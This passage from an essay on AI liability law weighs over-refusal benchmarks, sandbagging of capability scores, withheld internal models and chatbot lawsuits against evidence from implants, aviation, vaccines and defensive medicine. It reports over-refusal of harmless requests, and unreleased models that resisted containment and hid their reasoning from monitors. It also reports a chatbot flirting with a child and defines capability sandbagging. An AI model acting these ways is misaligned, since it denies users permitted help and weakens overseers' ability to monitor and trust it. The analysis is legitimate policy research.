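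Over-refusal can be worse in models that take spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found average rates of 66.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 48.8 percent for Qwen3-Omni. Every model tested refused less often when it also received a written description of the background.

The prompts in these tests were chosen because they are likely to provoke refusals, so the figures don't show how often a model refuses ordinary requests. The figures are also weak evidence about liability. Companies that face much the same law produced models whose refusal rates on FalseReject differ by a factor of three, so their training choices must matter a great deal. Background information reduced refusals without changing anybody's legal position, which suggests that models often misunderstand what people are asking. Some refusals, such as refusing to discuss a video game, don't protect the developer from lawsuits at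 all. The tests do show that a developer that sets out to block a dangerous use will block some harmless ones too.

### Keeping the strong model in-house

A company can profit from a model without selling it, for example by having it write code or help design the next model. Ramakrishnan points out that American product liability does not cover purely internal use, because it applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. He imagines a developer that never releases a model but uses it as a sales agent on online message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks him. The brother has no product liability claim because the developer never distributed the model, but he can still sue for negligence if the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Negligence also covers a developer that guards a model so badly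 that an employee steals it and uses it to hurt people.

The gap in European law may be smaller because the directive also covers systems put into service, which could include commercial use within the EU even without a sale.

Where product liability covers sales but not internal use, it can favour internal use over release. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million if sold, before any damages, and $80 million if used internally. If product claims over customers' use would come to $30 million, the developer would earn $10 million more by keeping the model to itself, even if customers would have valued it far above the price. A careful developer would sell the model if it faced only negligence claims. It would also sell under a strict rule that covered the whole activity, as the rule for blasting does, if internal use would cause about as much harm as release. The effect therefore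 comes from the gap in coverage, and it will be weak in most American states because their test for design defects is so close to negligence.

Developers already hold back their strongest models. On 24 November 2026 Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public models, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff have debated keeping future models internal. The reported reason was safety, not liability. The models have been hard to contain in internal tests, and researchers say some hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even when doing so is costly.

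Safety and liability are hard to separate as reasons for withholding a model, because a model that a developer can't control is also likely to cost it money in court. But employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If the employees are right, releasing the models is more profitable than withholding them, even after expected damages, and fear of lawsuits isn't why the developer withholds them.

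The public can still benefit from a model that stays in-house. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can use the result. Unreleased models can also endanger the public. They were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic has said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some people at the companies favour a compromise in which outsiders can reach the strongest models only through particular products, such as those for science or business. Product liability could then apply to those products.

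### Understating a model's ability in tests

Capability sandbagging means making a system perform, or appear to perform, below its real ability. The term often describes a model that does this itself, but a developer can also do it by publishing results that understate its model's ability. Anyone who claims that strict liability causes this has to explain what the developer gains. A low score does not by itself reduce what a strictly liable developer owes. Damages for a computer break-in depend on the victim's losses, so they are the same whether the model scored 20 or 90 on a hacking test.

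A low score does save money if a legal duty begins at a measured level of ability. Suppose a law makes developers strictly liable for break-ins by any model that scores above 70 on a hacking test, and leaves other models under negligence. A careful developer has a model that can score 75 and will cause $40 million of harm that reasonable care can't prevent. If the developer reports a score of 65 and nobody finds out, it saves the $40 million. If someone does find out, it pays the $40 million plus, say, $120 million in punitive damages and fines. With a probability q of discovery:

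Expected cost of understating = q × $160 million

This is less than $40 million whenever q is below 25 percent. The threshold creates the incentive to understate, because if the law made developers strictly liable whatever their models scored, understating would save nothing and would still risk the $120 million.

This is a problem for proposals to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, because somebody has to decide which models have them, and test scores are the obvious evidence. This problem adds to the objection about external benefits that Ramakrishnan emphasizes. It is more serious for a statute with a numerical cut-off than for a judge who decides after an accident, since the judge can also consider what the model did. A developer just above the cut-off might also weaken its model until it really does score 69. That would be a loss of capability, though perhaps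 one the legislature intended. Neither American common law nor the European directive makes liability depend on a score, so for now these are predictions.

Insurers can create a similar temptation if they base premiums on test results, although an insurer can often refuse to pay a customer that misled it. Scores are also evidence in court. A plaintiff who claims that a model helped a criminal break into a network must show that the model could have helped, and a high score makes that easier. Ramakrishnan argues that such evidence hurts a developer more under strict liability than under negligence, where the plaintiff must also prove carelessness. But negligence also gives developers a reason to understate capability, because a low score makes modest precautions look reasonable.

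Developers also have a reason to report high scores, because more capable models sell better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A company trying to hide dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to advertise this one. The incentive to understate is probably stronger for abilities that have no market, such as helping to design a pathogen.

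When a developer understates a model's ability without changing the model, users still get its full capability, but with less warning. Businesses that trust the reported score may install too few safeguards, and some victims lose compensation they would have received under a higher score.

### What companies changed after chatbot lawsuits

The best-known reductions so far followed lawsuits over chatbots and young people, and Character.AI made the largest. In October 2024, on the day the *Garcia* suit was filed, the company introduced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat altogether by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that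 the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to let them keep making videos, stories and streams with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in force from 25 November.

The company gave inquiries from regulators as one reason. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, it also referred to questions about how teenagers "do, and should, interact with this new technology." At the time, several families were suing the company, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven companies over chatbots' effects on children. It is unknown how much of the change was due to the lawsuits alone.

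The ban was defensive design if teenagers lost more from it than they gained in safety, but nobody has measured either. Some details suggest that the company was protecting itself. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but told Nolan that the company had not addressed what sudden removal might do to teenagers who had become dependent on the chatbots. It had also left in place the design features that encourage dependence, which affect adults as well. A company concerned only with preventing harm would probably have changed those features for everyone.

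The case for reasonable care is stronger. The alleged harms included suicide, and the narrower limits were not working well. Earlier in October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reports that another plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove earlier fault, so the company could make the change without conceding the lawsuits.

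Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." The court filings do not show that liability destroyed the product. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the failure but that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The product also survived. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid more than $32 million for the platform and describes the buyer as committed to the company's safety standards. The new owner will have to decide whether to keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

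OpenAI chose a narrower response. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. The same day OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls, and it released them on 29 September. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours of use, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of self-harm. These controls barely affect adult users and address the danger alleged in the lawsuit, so they look like reasonable care, although they help only families that use them.

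OpenAI had also made ChatGPT more cautious with everyone, and it later reversed much of this. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had restricted the chatbot out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said new tools would let the company relax most of the restrictions. By his account, OpenAI used a broad precaution until it had a more precise one, which a court could well consider reasonable. Keeping the broad restrictions after the better tools arrived would have been closer to defensive design.

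Many people mistook a third OpenAI change for a cut in capability. A usage policy that took effect on 29 October 2025 forbids users from obtaining tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI denied rumours that ChatGPT would no longer discuss these subjects and said the model's behavior had not changed. OpenAI said it made the change to have one set of policies for all its products. The sentence about licensed advice already appears in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October.

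ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked after this change, so it was neither defensive design nor a precaution. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes the change as an attempt to shift responsibility to users. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted there, thinks it may not hold up in court and expects it to hurt people who represent themselves, because they will keep relying on the chatbot. Such wording would help much less in Europe, because the directive bars contract terms of this kind.

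Companies made all these changes under negligence and defect-based product liability, so the changes are not evidence of what a stricter rule would do. They do show that companies will restrict their products without one, especially when regulators and journalists are also paying attention. Meta, for example, announced its own parental controls after Reuters reported that its internal guidelines let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

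A stricter rule could still affect which restriction a company chooses. Under negligence, a chatbot provider with good parental controls has a strong defence if a teenager is harmed. Under the New Jersey bill that Giella describes, the controls would reduce the provider's expected damages but not give it that defence. If teenagers brought in little revenue, the provider might find it cheaper to exclude them, as Character.AI did, than to make the product safer for them.

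## What product liability did to product design and innovation

The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI came months after lawsuits, but they can't show how liability affects what an industry invents over many years. The best evidence for that comes from older industries. Critics of liability often begin with a broad pattern, as the policy writer Dean Ball does in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He observes that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort claims. His examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers, social media and, above all, software, whose makers disclaim liability in contracts that users have to accept.

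The pattern doesn't show that legal protection caused the innovation. Governments often protect an industry because they already expect a lot from it. The US government wanted COVID vaccines quickly, so it helped pay for development and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, as well as shielding the makers from lawsuits. Software is cheap to copy and rarely injures anyone physically, so it would probably have attracted many inventors and few lawsuits under any liability rule. Ball's list also leaves out industries that invent a great deal while facing many lawsuits, such as drugs, medical devices and cars.

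The economist Kip Viscusi reports that, within manufacturing, industries with rapid technological change or many patents have higher liability costs relative to their sales (Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*). He thinks this is because courts dislike novelty, but new products may also be riskier. To measure liability's effects, researchers need to compare companies or products that are alike in most other ways.

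### Research spending and liability costs

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s by how much liability cost them. Companies with higher liability costs did more research and introduced more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but did less when they were very high. At the sample's average cost, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 percent, so a company that would otherwise have spent 4 percent of its sales on research spent 4.6 percent. The increase was greater for research on products than on manufacturing processes. This makes sense if companies were worried about design-defect claims, which they could reduce by redesigning their products.

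The comparison does not prove that liability costs increase research, because companies that invent more may sell riskier products and pay more for insurance as a result. Viscusi writes that "sorting out causality remains difficult." He also doubts that all the additional products were worth having, since nobody knows whether consumers would have paid for the extra safety.

The study measured companies' liability costs, not which rule imposed them, so it can't separate the effect of strict liability from that of an equally expensive negligence rule. It gives a reason to doubt that more liability always means less innovation. But nobody knows at what liability cost the effect on AI developers' innovation would turn negative, or how close they are to that point now.

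The fall at high costs may be partly because courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly. Viscusi asked a sample of state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was 1 in 150,000, though the true figure could have been between zero and 1 in 50,000. The new drug could be expected to kill a third fewer patients, yet 57 percent of the judges chose the old one. They explained that people blame companies less for well-known hazards.

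The same bias could work against an AI agent that makes fewer but stranger mistakes than its predecessor. The bias matters most where a court has to judge the developer's choice, as under negligence and the American test for design defects. The strictest rule, liability for any harm caused, requires no such judgment. It would therefore put new technology at less of a disadvantage in this respect, although the developer would pay more often.

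### When the customers are liable

Liability also creates demand for inventions that prevent accidents. Between 1985 and 2005, many American states capped the damages patients could win from doctors for pain and suffering and other losses that have no market price. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo tested the effect on invention by comparing medical device patents in states with and without such caps. Patenting in medical instruments fell by roughly 14 percent under the caps, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute. It should have risen if liability mainly discouraged invention.

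Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely, and that caps weaken this demand. As this explanation predicts, the effect was strongest in the medical fields where doctors are most likely to face a claim. The caps did not seem to change the number of highest- or lowest-quality inventions, so liability probably encouraged useful improvements rather than breakthroughs. An earlier version of the paper reports that the fall came mainly from inventors in the states that passed the caps. That is a little surprising in an industry that sells nationwide, but it would make sense if inventors work closely with nearby doctors.

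Malpractice law is a negligence rule, and here it applied to the people who used the devices, not the companies that made them, so the closest comparison in AI is with deployers. A hospital that must pay when its diagnostic system misses a tumour has reason to spend more on a model that misses fewer, or on software that checks the model's answers. Tsoy's model of the AI market leads to the same prediction. In such cases, liability would increase demand for capability, at least where a more capable model makes fewer errors. The effect depends on whether deployers can tell a safer model from a riskier one, which is probably easier for a hospital than for a small shop.

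### How DuPont won in court and left the market

The strongest evidence that liability can stop innovation comes from DuPont, a chemical company that won the lawsuits against it. DuPont had supplied a polymer for the jaw joint implants made by Vitek, the leading American manufacturer of such implants in the 1980s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vitek's implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it until they began to see implants fragmenting and patients losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont.

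Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a total of a few thousand dollars from the business. It now faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending the lawsuits took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit.

DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which were facing lawsuits over silicone breast implants, stopped in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the other suppliers demanded that customers promise to cover the supplier's legal costs and prove they had the insurance and assets to do so.

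Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied what this did to inventions. Their 2019 working version explains the suppliers' decision with a short model. Suppose no implant maker will pay more than $1 for the material in one implant, and that the share of makers willing to buy falls evenly from 100 percent at a price of zero to none at $1. The material costs almost nothing to produce, but each sale brings an expected legal cost of l dollars. If the supplier charges p, its profit is

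(p − l) × (1 − p)

The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. Without legal costs, it charges 50 cents and half the makers buy. With legal costs of 40 cents, it charges 70 cents and 30 percent buy. Once l exceeds $1, no price can both cover the legal cost and attract a customer, so the supplier stops selling to implant makers. It still has nearly as much reason to develop new materials, because the actual suppliers' other markets were vastly larger than implants.

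To test the model, Galasso and Luo compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could themselves have discouraged inventors. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, the average narrow category of implant technology produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the trend in other devices, a shortfall of 36 percent. Patents on the affected polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

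Two findings suggest that the shortage of suppliers mattered a great deal to the fall in implant patenting, which could also have come from patients losing trust in implants generally or implant makers fearing lawsuits against themselves. Hospital records show no significant fall in implant procedures compared with other procedures. Foreign implant makers faced the same American patients and courts but could buy materials abroad more easily, and their patenting held up better. Patents that later inventors cited heavily declined too, so the losses were not confined to minor ideas.

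Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects companies that supply materials or parts for implants, as long as what they supply isn't defective and they don't help design, test or produce the implant. Patenting recovered four to five years later, but no surge made up for the missing years, so the earlier inventions seem to have been lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence that the act worked, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them better protection. They estimate the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this doesn't fully account for the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

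Strict liability played a small part in DuPont's exit from the market. DuPont kept winning in court because the common law already protected suppliers of sound raw materials. It left because of the cost and uncertainty of defending itself, which suppliers can also face under negligence. A strict rule that made clear who was liable might have driven away fewer suppliers than a negligence rule that left that unclear.

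Galasso and Luo expect the same thing to happen where a large supplier serves many industries, its customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if sued, and the harm is too unpredictable to write a contract about. They mention AI as a likely example. Cloud providers resemble DuPont most closely, because they rent general-purpose computers to all kinds of businesses and often know little about what a customer's model does. If victims of a bankrupt AI start-up could sue its cloud provider, providers might refuse to serve start-ups in risky fields. So far they have been more accommodating, and Hyperdimensional notes that they routinely agree to cover customers' losses from low-risk uses. They also have more to lose than DuPont did, because AI companies are among their largest customers, whereas DuPont lost almost nothing by abandoning implants.

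A model developer is in DuPont's position when it sells access to a small company that makes software for surgeons. It could forbid all medical uses of its model, and the deployers would lose their products, as the implant makers did. But a developer designs and tests its model, so a law like the 1998 act might not protect it. It can usually see how customers use the model and cut off one careless company without abandoning a whole industry. Developers of open weights can't do this or take back a model that people have already downloaded, so they could only stop releasing new ones.

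### What device makers did during lawsuits

DuPont had little to gain from staying in the implant business, but a company that depends on the product in dispute has more reason to stay and improve it. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants in 37 large groups of federal lawsuits, totaling 215,483 cases.

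In a year without active litigation, these defendants had a 37 percent chance of applying to the FDA to sell at least one new product in the category at issue. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Litigation lasted about seven years on average. Competitors also introduced fewer products in the same category, though the drop was about half as large. The defendants didn't introduce fewer products in other categories, even closely related ones. New product introductions returned to their earlier rate from about the second year after litigation ended.

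Companies did not patent less during the lawsuits, so they apparently kept inventing but held back from selling the results. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies feared a redesign would look like an admission that the old product was defective. The rule against using later improvements to prove earlier fault varies between states, and lawyers can use such evidence for other purposes. Litigation does harm when it leads a company to delay a safety improvement for this reason.

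Products that attract lawsuits may have had poor prospects anyway, so Galasso and Luo looked for factors that changed the likelihood of lawsuits but were unrelated to those prospects. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device report many problems in bulk, and it did not publish these reports. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but the 5.8 million unpublished ones did not. This makes sense because plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for possible cases.

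The other change was the Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that devices approved through the FDA's most demanding process are exempt from many state-law claims. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and litigation was no longer linked to fewer new products among them. Analyses based on the hidden reports and on the ruling both support the conclusion that litigation itself slowed new products. The size of the effect is less certain. When Galasso and Luo allowed for trends within very narrow types of device, their main estimate fell by half and was only weakly significant.

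Devices introduced during and after litigation also appear to have been safer. They had fewer reports of injury and death, which made up a smaller share of all reported problems. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so some of the decline in injuries may only reflect fewer users. Companies also shifted their patenting towards safety during the lawsuits.

Most of these lawsuits ended in settlements, and the slowdown did not differ significantly when the company won. The study therefore measures the effects of litigation under American product liability law, which for design defects is close to negligence. A truly strict rule could increase the number of successful claims, but it could also shorten disputes, since the parties would have less to argue about. Galasso and Luo think that faster litigation would bring new products back sooner.

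AI developers are unlikely to wait seven years before releasing another model, because competitors would overtake them. Lawsuits over AI have also moved faster so far. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* about 15 months after it began, and OpenAI and Character.AI changed their chatbots while cases against them were pending. However, a device maker can pause its hip implants and go on selling pacemakers, while one AI model may give medical advice, write code and talk to teenagers. A developer can restrict the disputed use, but if the fault lies in the model itself, the delay could affect everything the model does.

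The finding about hidden reports probably applies to AI under either rule. Outsiders often can't tell that a model caused their loss, and a public record of incidents would help them find out and sue.

### Small aircraft

American companies sold about 18,000 general aviation aircraft (civil aircraft other than airliners) in 1978, but only 928 in 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame liability, calculating that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90 percent. Cessna stopped making small propeller planes. Viscusi puts the average cost of liability insurance at $100,000 per new plane.

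That average probably exaggerates the cost of building one more plane. Manufacturers' insurance had to cover lawsuits over any aircraft they had ever made. When production falls, the cost of covering old planes is spread over fewer new ones, so the average rises even if each new plane is no riskier. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability in the U.S. General Aviation Manufacturing* (1993) treats liability as one of several possible causes of the decline in production, though the one that people considered most important. The early 1980s also brought recession and high interest rates, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes, which last for decades.

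If liability did cause most of the decline, it may have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents, including more fatal ones. Similarly, if liability makes the newest AI models expensive or unavailable, some people could keep using older, less reliable ones or download open weights from a developer that no court can reach.

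In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' product liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. Lawsuits had peaked at 900 a year in the early 1980s and were down to 80 in 2001. Cessna started making small planes again, and the industry's production rose substantially, though it never returned to its 1978 level. That could mean liability was only part of the problem, or that 18 years of it was still a heavy burden.

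The act also made it unusually easy to separate users' response to liability from manufacturers'. When a manufacturer is no longer liable, it may build less safe products while its customers become more careful, and the accident rate combines both effects. But a company can do very little about the design of a plane it built 18 years ago. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) therefore compared accidents among planes older and younger than 18 years, before and after the act. Any change in the older planes' relative safety had to come mainly from the people who owned and flew them.

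Accidents fell by about 11 percent in the 2008 version of the study and by 13.6 percent in the published version, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The 2008 version gives almost the same figure for planes that turned 18 in later years. A test that used 1987 as a made-up date for the law found no effect, which suggests that the result isn't just a feature of old planes. A comparison of only planes aged 17 and 19 found a fall of about 15 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

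Owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer retired more of their planes and flew much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. They had taken less care when the manufacturer could be made to bear the loss, which economists call moral hazard. This is striking because pilots risk their own lives whether or not anyone can sue.

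Courts at the time applied a stricter rule to aircraft designs than most American courts would now. Ball explains in a correction to an earlier essay that judges applied strict liability to design defects for several decades, until an influential restatement of the law in 1998 favoured weighing risks against benefits. Plaintiffs still had to prove a defect, but general aviation is probably the closest of these cases to what economists mean by strict liability. Manufacturers responded mostly by making fewer planes. The accident study covers only planes that manufacturers had already built, so it does not show whether liability led them to design better ones.

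The lesson about users applies best to AI where the user controls the risk. A deployer decides which files an agent may open and whether a person must approve its actions. If the law makes only the developer pay for harm, the deployer has less reason to be strict about permissions. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by keeping careless deployers liable too, or by reducing compensation for careless victims. The problem hardly arises with strangers such as the woman who lost her photographs, since they have little control over the agent.

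An AI developer's exposure to liability for old products depends on how it releases them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off a version that has become too risky. A developer can't switch off copies of a model it released with open weights, so these may remain in use for years, much like old Cessnas. Under the EU's new directive, a victim's right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, a limit similar to the aviation act's.

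### Vaccines

Childhood vaccines fit Ball's account better than most products. In the 1980s, parents sued over injuries they attributed to vaccines, especially the whooping cough vaccine. Several manufacturers left the market, and prices rose sharply. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited manufacturers' liability and set up a no-fault scheme that compensates injured people from a tax on each dose.

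The economist Amy Finkelstein later studied three policies, including the 1986 act, that made existing vaccines more attractive to produce. Galasso and Luo report that she found the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand by recommending or paying for vaccination, so the combined figure doesn't show how much the protection from lawsuits contributed.

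Plaintiffs in the vaccine lawsuits of the 1980s generally argued that the vaccine was badly designed or that the maker had failed to warn of its dangers, so the suits did not test liability for every harm a product causes. But companies responded to rising liability costs as Shavell's theory would suggest, by charging more and supplying less. This is especially harmful with vaccines because a vaccinated child also protects other children. The external benefit is therefore large compared with the harm that remains after reasonable care. By the test E < R/2, making the manufacturer pay for all of that harm would reduce vaccination too much.

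The 1986 vaccine scheme still adds the cost of injuries to the price through a tax, but manufacturers of the same vaccine pay the same amount per dose whatever their safety record. The scheme therefore gives up some of the incentive to make a safer product in return for a more secure supply. A similar fund might suit an AI system with one well-defined use, such as reading hospital X-rays, where officials could count the scans and list the typical errors. A fund for a general-purpose agent would be much harder to design, because nobody could list the injuries the agent might cause or say what unit of use to tax.

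## What malpractice liability did to doctors' decisions

Vaccine makers responded to lawsuits by raising prices or leaving the market. Doctors can also change how they treat each patient, just as an AI developer can change how its model answers each kind of question. American states have revised their malpractice laws many times over the past forty years, so economists have been able to study how doctors react.

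Doctors practise defensive medicine when they choose a treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than to help the patient. Courtemanche and Garuccio explain in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026) that the term usually refers to "positive" defensive medicine, which is unnecessary care, such as a scan ordered to show that the doctor took every possible step. Doctors practise "negative" defensive medicine when they avoid risky procedures, and sometimes risky patients, because a bad outcome could lead to a lawsuit.

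For an AI developer, the equivalent of a needless scan is a warning that tells users nothing useful, or a refusal meant mainly to show a court that the developer was cautious. The equivalent of turning away a risky patient is withholding a whole use, such as medical advice, or excluding a whole group of users, as Character.AI did with teenagers.

The USC Schaeffer Center's *Why Do So Many Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* reports that between 60 and 90 percent of American doctors say they order care solely for legal protection. Fewer seem to avoid risky services or patients. In a 2012 Chicago survey cited in *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice*, 96 percent of hospital residents reported taking extra measures, while 43 percent admitted occasionally avoiding such services or patients. Surveys may exaggerate the problem, because doctors who resent malpractice law can blame it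 for tests they would have ordered anyway. Studies of what doctors did when the law changed are more reliable.

### Heart patients and capped damages

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Their records covered nearly all those who went to hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. They compared trends in states that had directly limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, with trends in other states.

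The direct limits reduced hospital spending in the year after the illness by 5 to 9 percent. The reduction was smaller for heart attacks than for ischemic heart disease, a less severe illness that gives doctors more choice about how intensively to treat it. The limits made no substantial difference to deaths, later heart attacks or heart failure. In *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (1999), Kessler later estimated that the extra treatment encouraged by liability cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived the year.

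Doctors were under pressure from the burden of legal defence as well as from damages. Kessler and McClellan later estimated that cutting that burden by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment by about 6 percent, and that resolving claims six months sooner would reduce hospital costs by 2.8 percent. They expected neither change to harm patients. The burden of legal defence also drove DuPont out of the implant market.

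Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio, who reviewed more than 100 findings, report that Sloan and Shadle found no detectable effect of tort reform on Medicare payments for heart attacks, strokes, breast cancer or diabetes. Avraham and Schanzenbach found that caps on noneconomic damages, which cover losses such as pain and suffering, reduced heart bypasses and angioplasties without changing deaths from coronary heart disease. Moghtaderi and colleagues also found fewer bypasses, but more spending on imaging. They suggest that doctors who worry less about lawsuits tolerate more uncertainty, which can raise or lower the cost of treatment.

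Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work was funded by a hospital association, conclude that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduce health spending and do not harm patients. They find no clear effect on diagnostic testing, even though needless tests are the best-known form of defensive medicine. Their conclusion about harm is slightly stronger than their evidence, because one study in their review found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents. The estimate of 5 to 9 percent is therefore plausible for elderly heart patients in the 1980s, but not for medicine as a whole.

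### Why two reforms had opposite effects on births

In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) examined millions of American births between 1989 and 2001 and found that caps on noneconomic damages increased both caesarean sections and complications of labour, while reforms of joint and several liability reduced both. If obstetricians perform caesareans to avoid blame for difficult births, as they often say, capping damages should have reduced caesareans.

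Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the defendants responsible. Suppose a court finds an obstetrician 60 percent at fault for a $1 million injury and the hospital 40 percent. The victim can collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which must then try to recover the obstetrician's share. If a reform limits each defendant to its own share, the hospital owes $400,000 and the obstetrician $600,000. This reform makes doctors more responsible for their own mistakes, whereas a cap on damages makes them less responsible.

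An unnecessary caesarean also exposes the mother to additional risks, as Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008) explains. A doctor who expects to be held liable for a bad outcome therefore has a reason to avoid unnecessary surgery, and caps on damages weaken that reason. The effects were smaller for high-risk births, where doctors have less choice.

Later research supports the finding on joint liability better than the one on caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which joint-liability reform improved obstetric care, three in which it had no effect and none in which it made care worse. But five studies found that caps had no effect on caesareans, at least in an important part of the sample. Averages may hide opposite effects on different patients. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2018) argue that weaker liability reduces spending on patients with good access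 to care but increases it for those with poor access. They found that caps lowered caesarean rates by 3 percent among mothers with good access.

An AI refusal can carry risks too, since a user who can't get an answer about a safe dose may guess. But a developer will seldom have to pay for an unnecessary refusal, while an obstetrician may have to pay for an unnecessary caesarean that goes wrong. Liability therefore discourages obstetricians from treating too much as well as too little, but does much less to discourage developers from refusing too often.

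### What happened when the standard changed

Caps on damages change how much a careless doctor pays but not what counts as careless. Courts have traditionally judged carelessness by looking at what other doctors do. Some states compared doctors with others in their own area and later switched to a national standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) found that the switch reduced the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests by 30 to 50 percent.

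For example, if doctors nationally perform a procedure on 30 of every 100 patients, the rate in a state at 20 would rise to between 23 and 25, and the rate in a state at 40 would fall to between 35 and 37. The same legal change would have opposite effects in the two states because doctors in both are safest doing what courts expect.

In a University of Chicago Law Review article, Frakes suggests that studies often find only a weak link between liability and health spending because courts defer to customary practice, which doctors' financial incentives have already pushed towards too much care. A cap on damages leaves that custom in place.

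Higher legal standards may also improve care. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that where quality had been poor, it rose when the law began to require better treatment. They found no sign that quality declined when legal standards fell or when states capped damages.

Negligence law could have a similar effect on AI developers. If most large developers add the same warning to medical answers, a developer that leaves it out may look careless, even if the warning does little good. But the pressure to conform should be weaker than it has been for doctors, because ordinary negligence law treats industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as the standard itself.

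### Patients who could not sue

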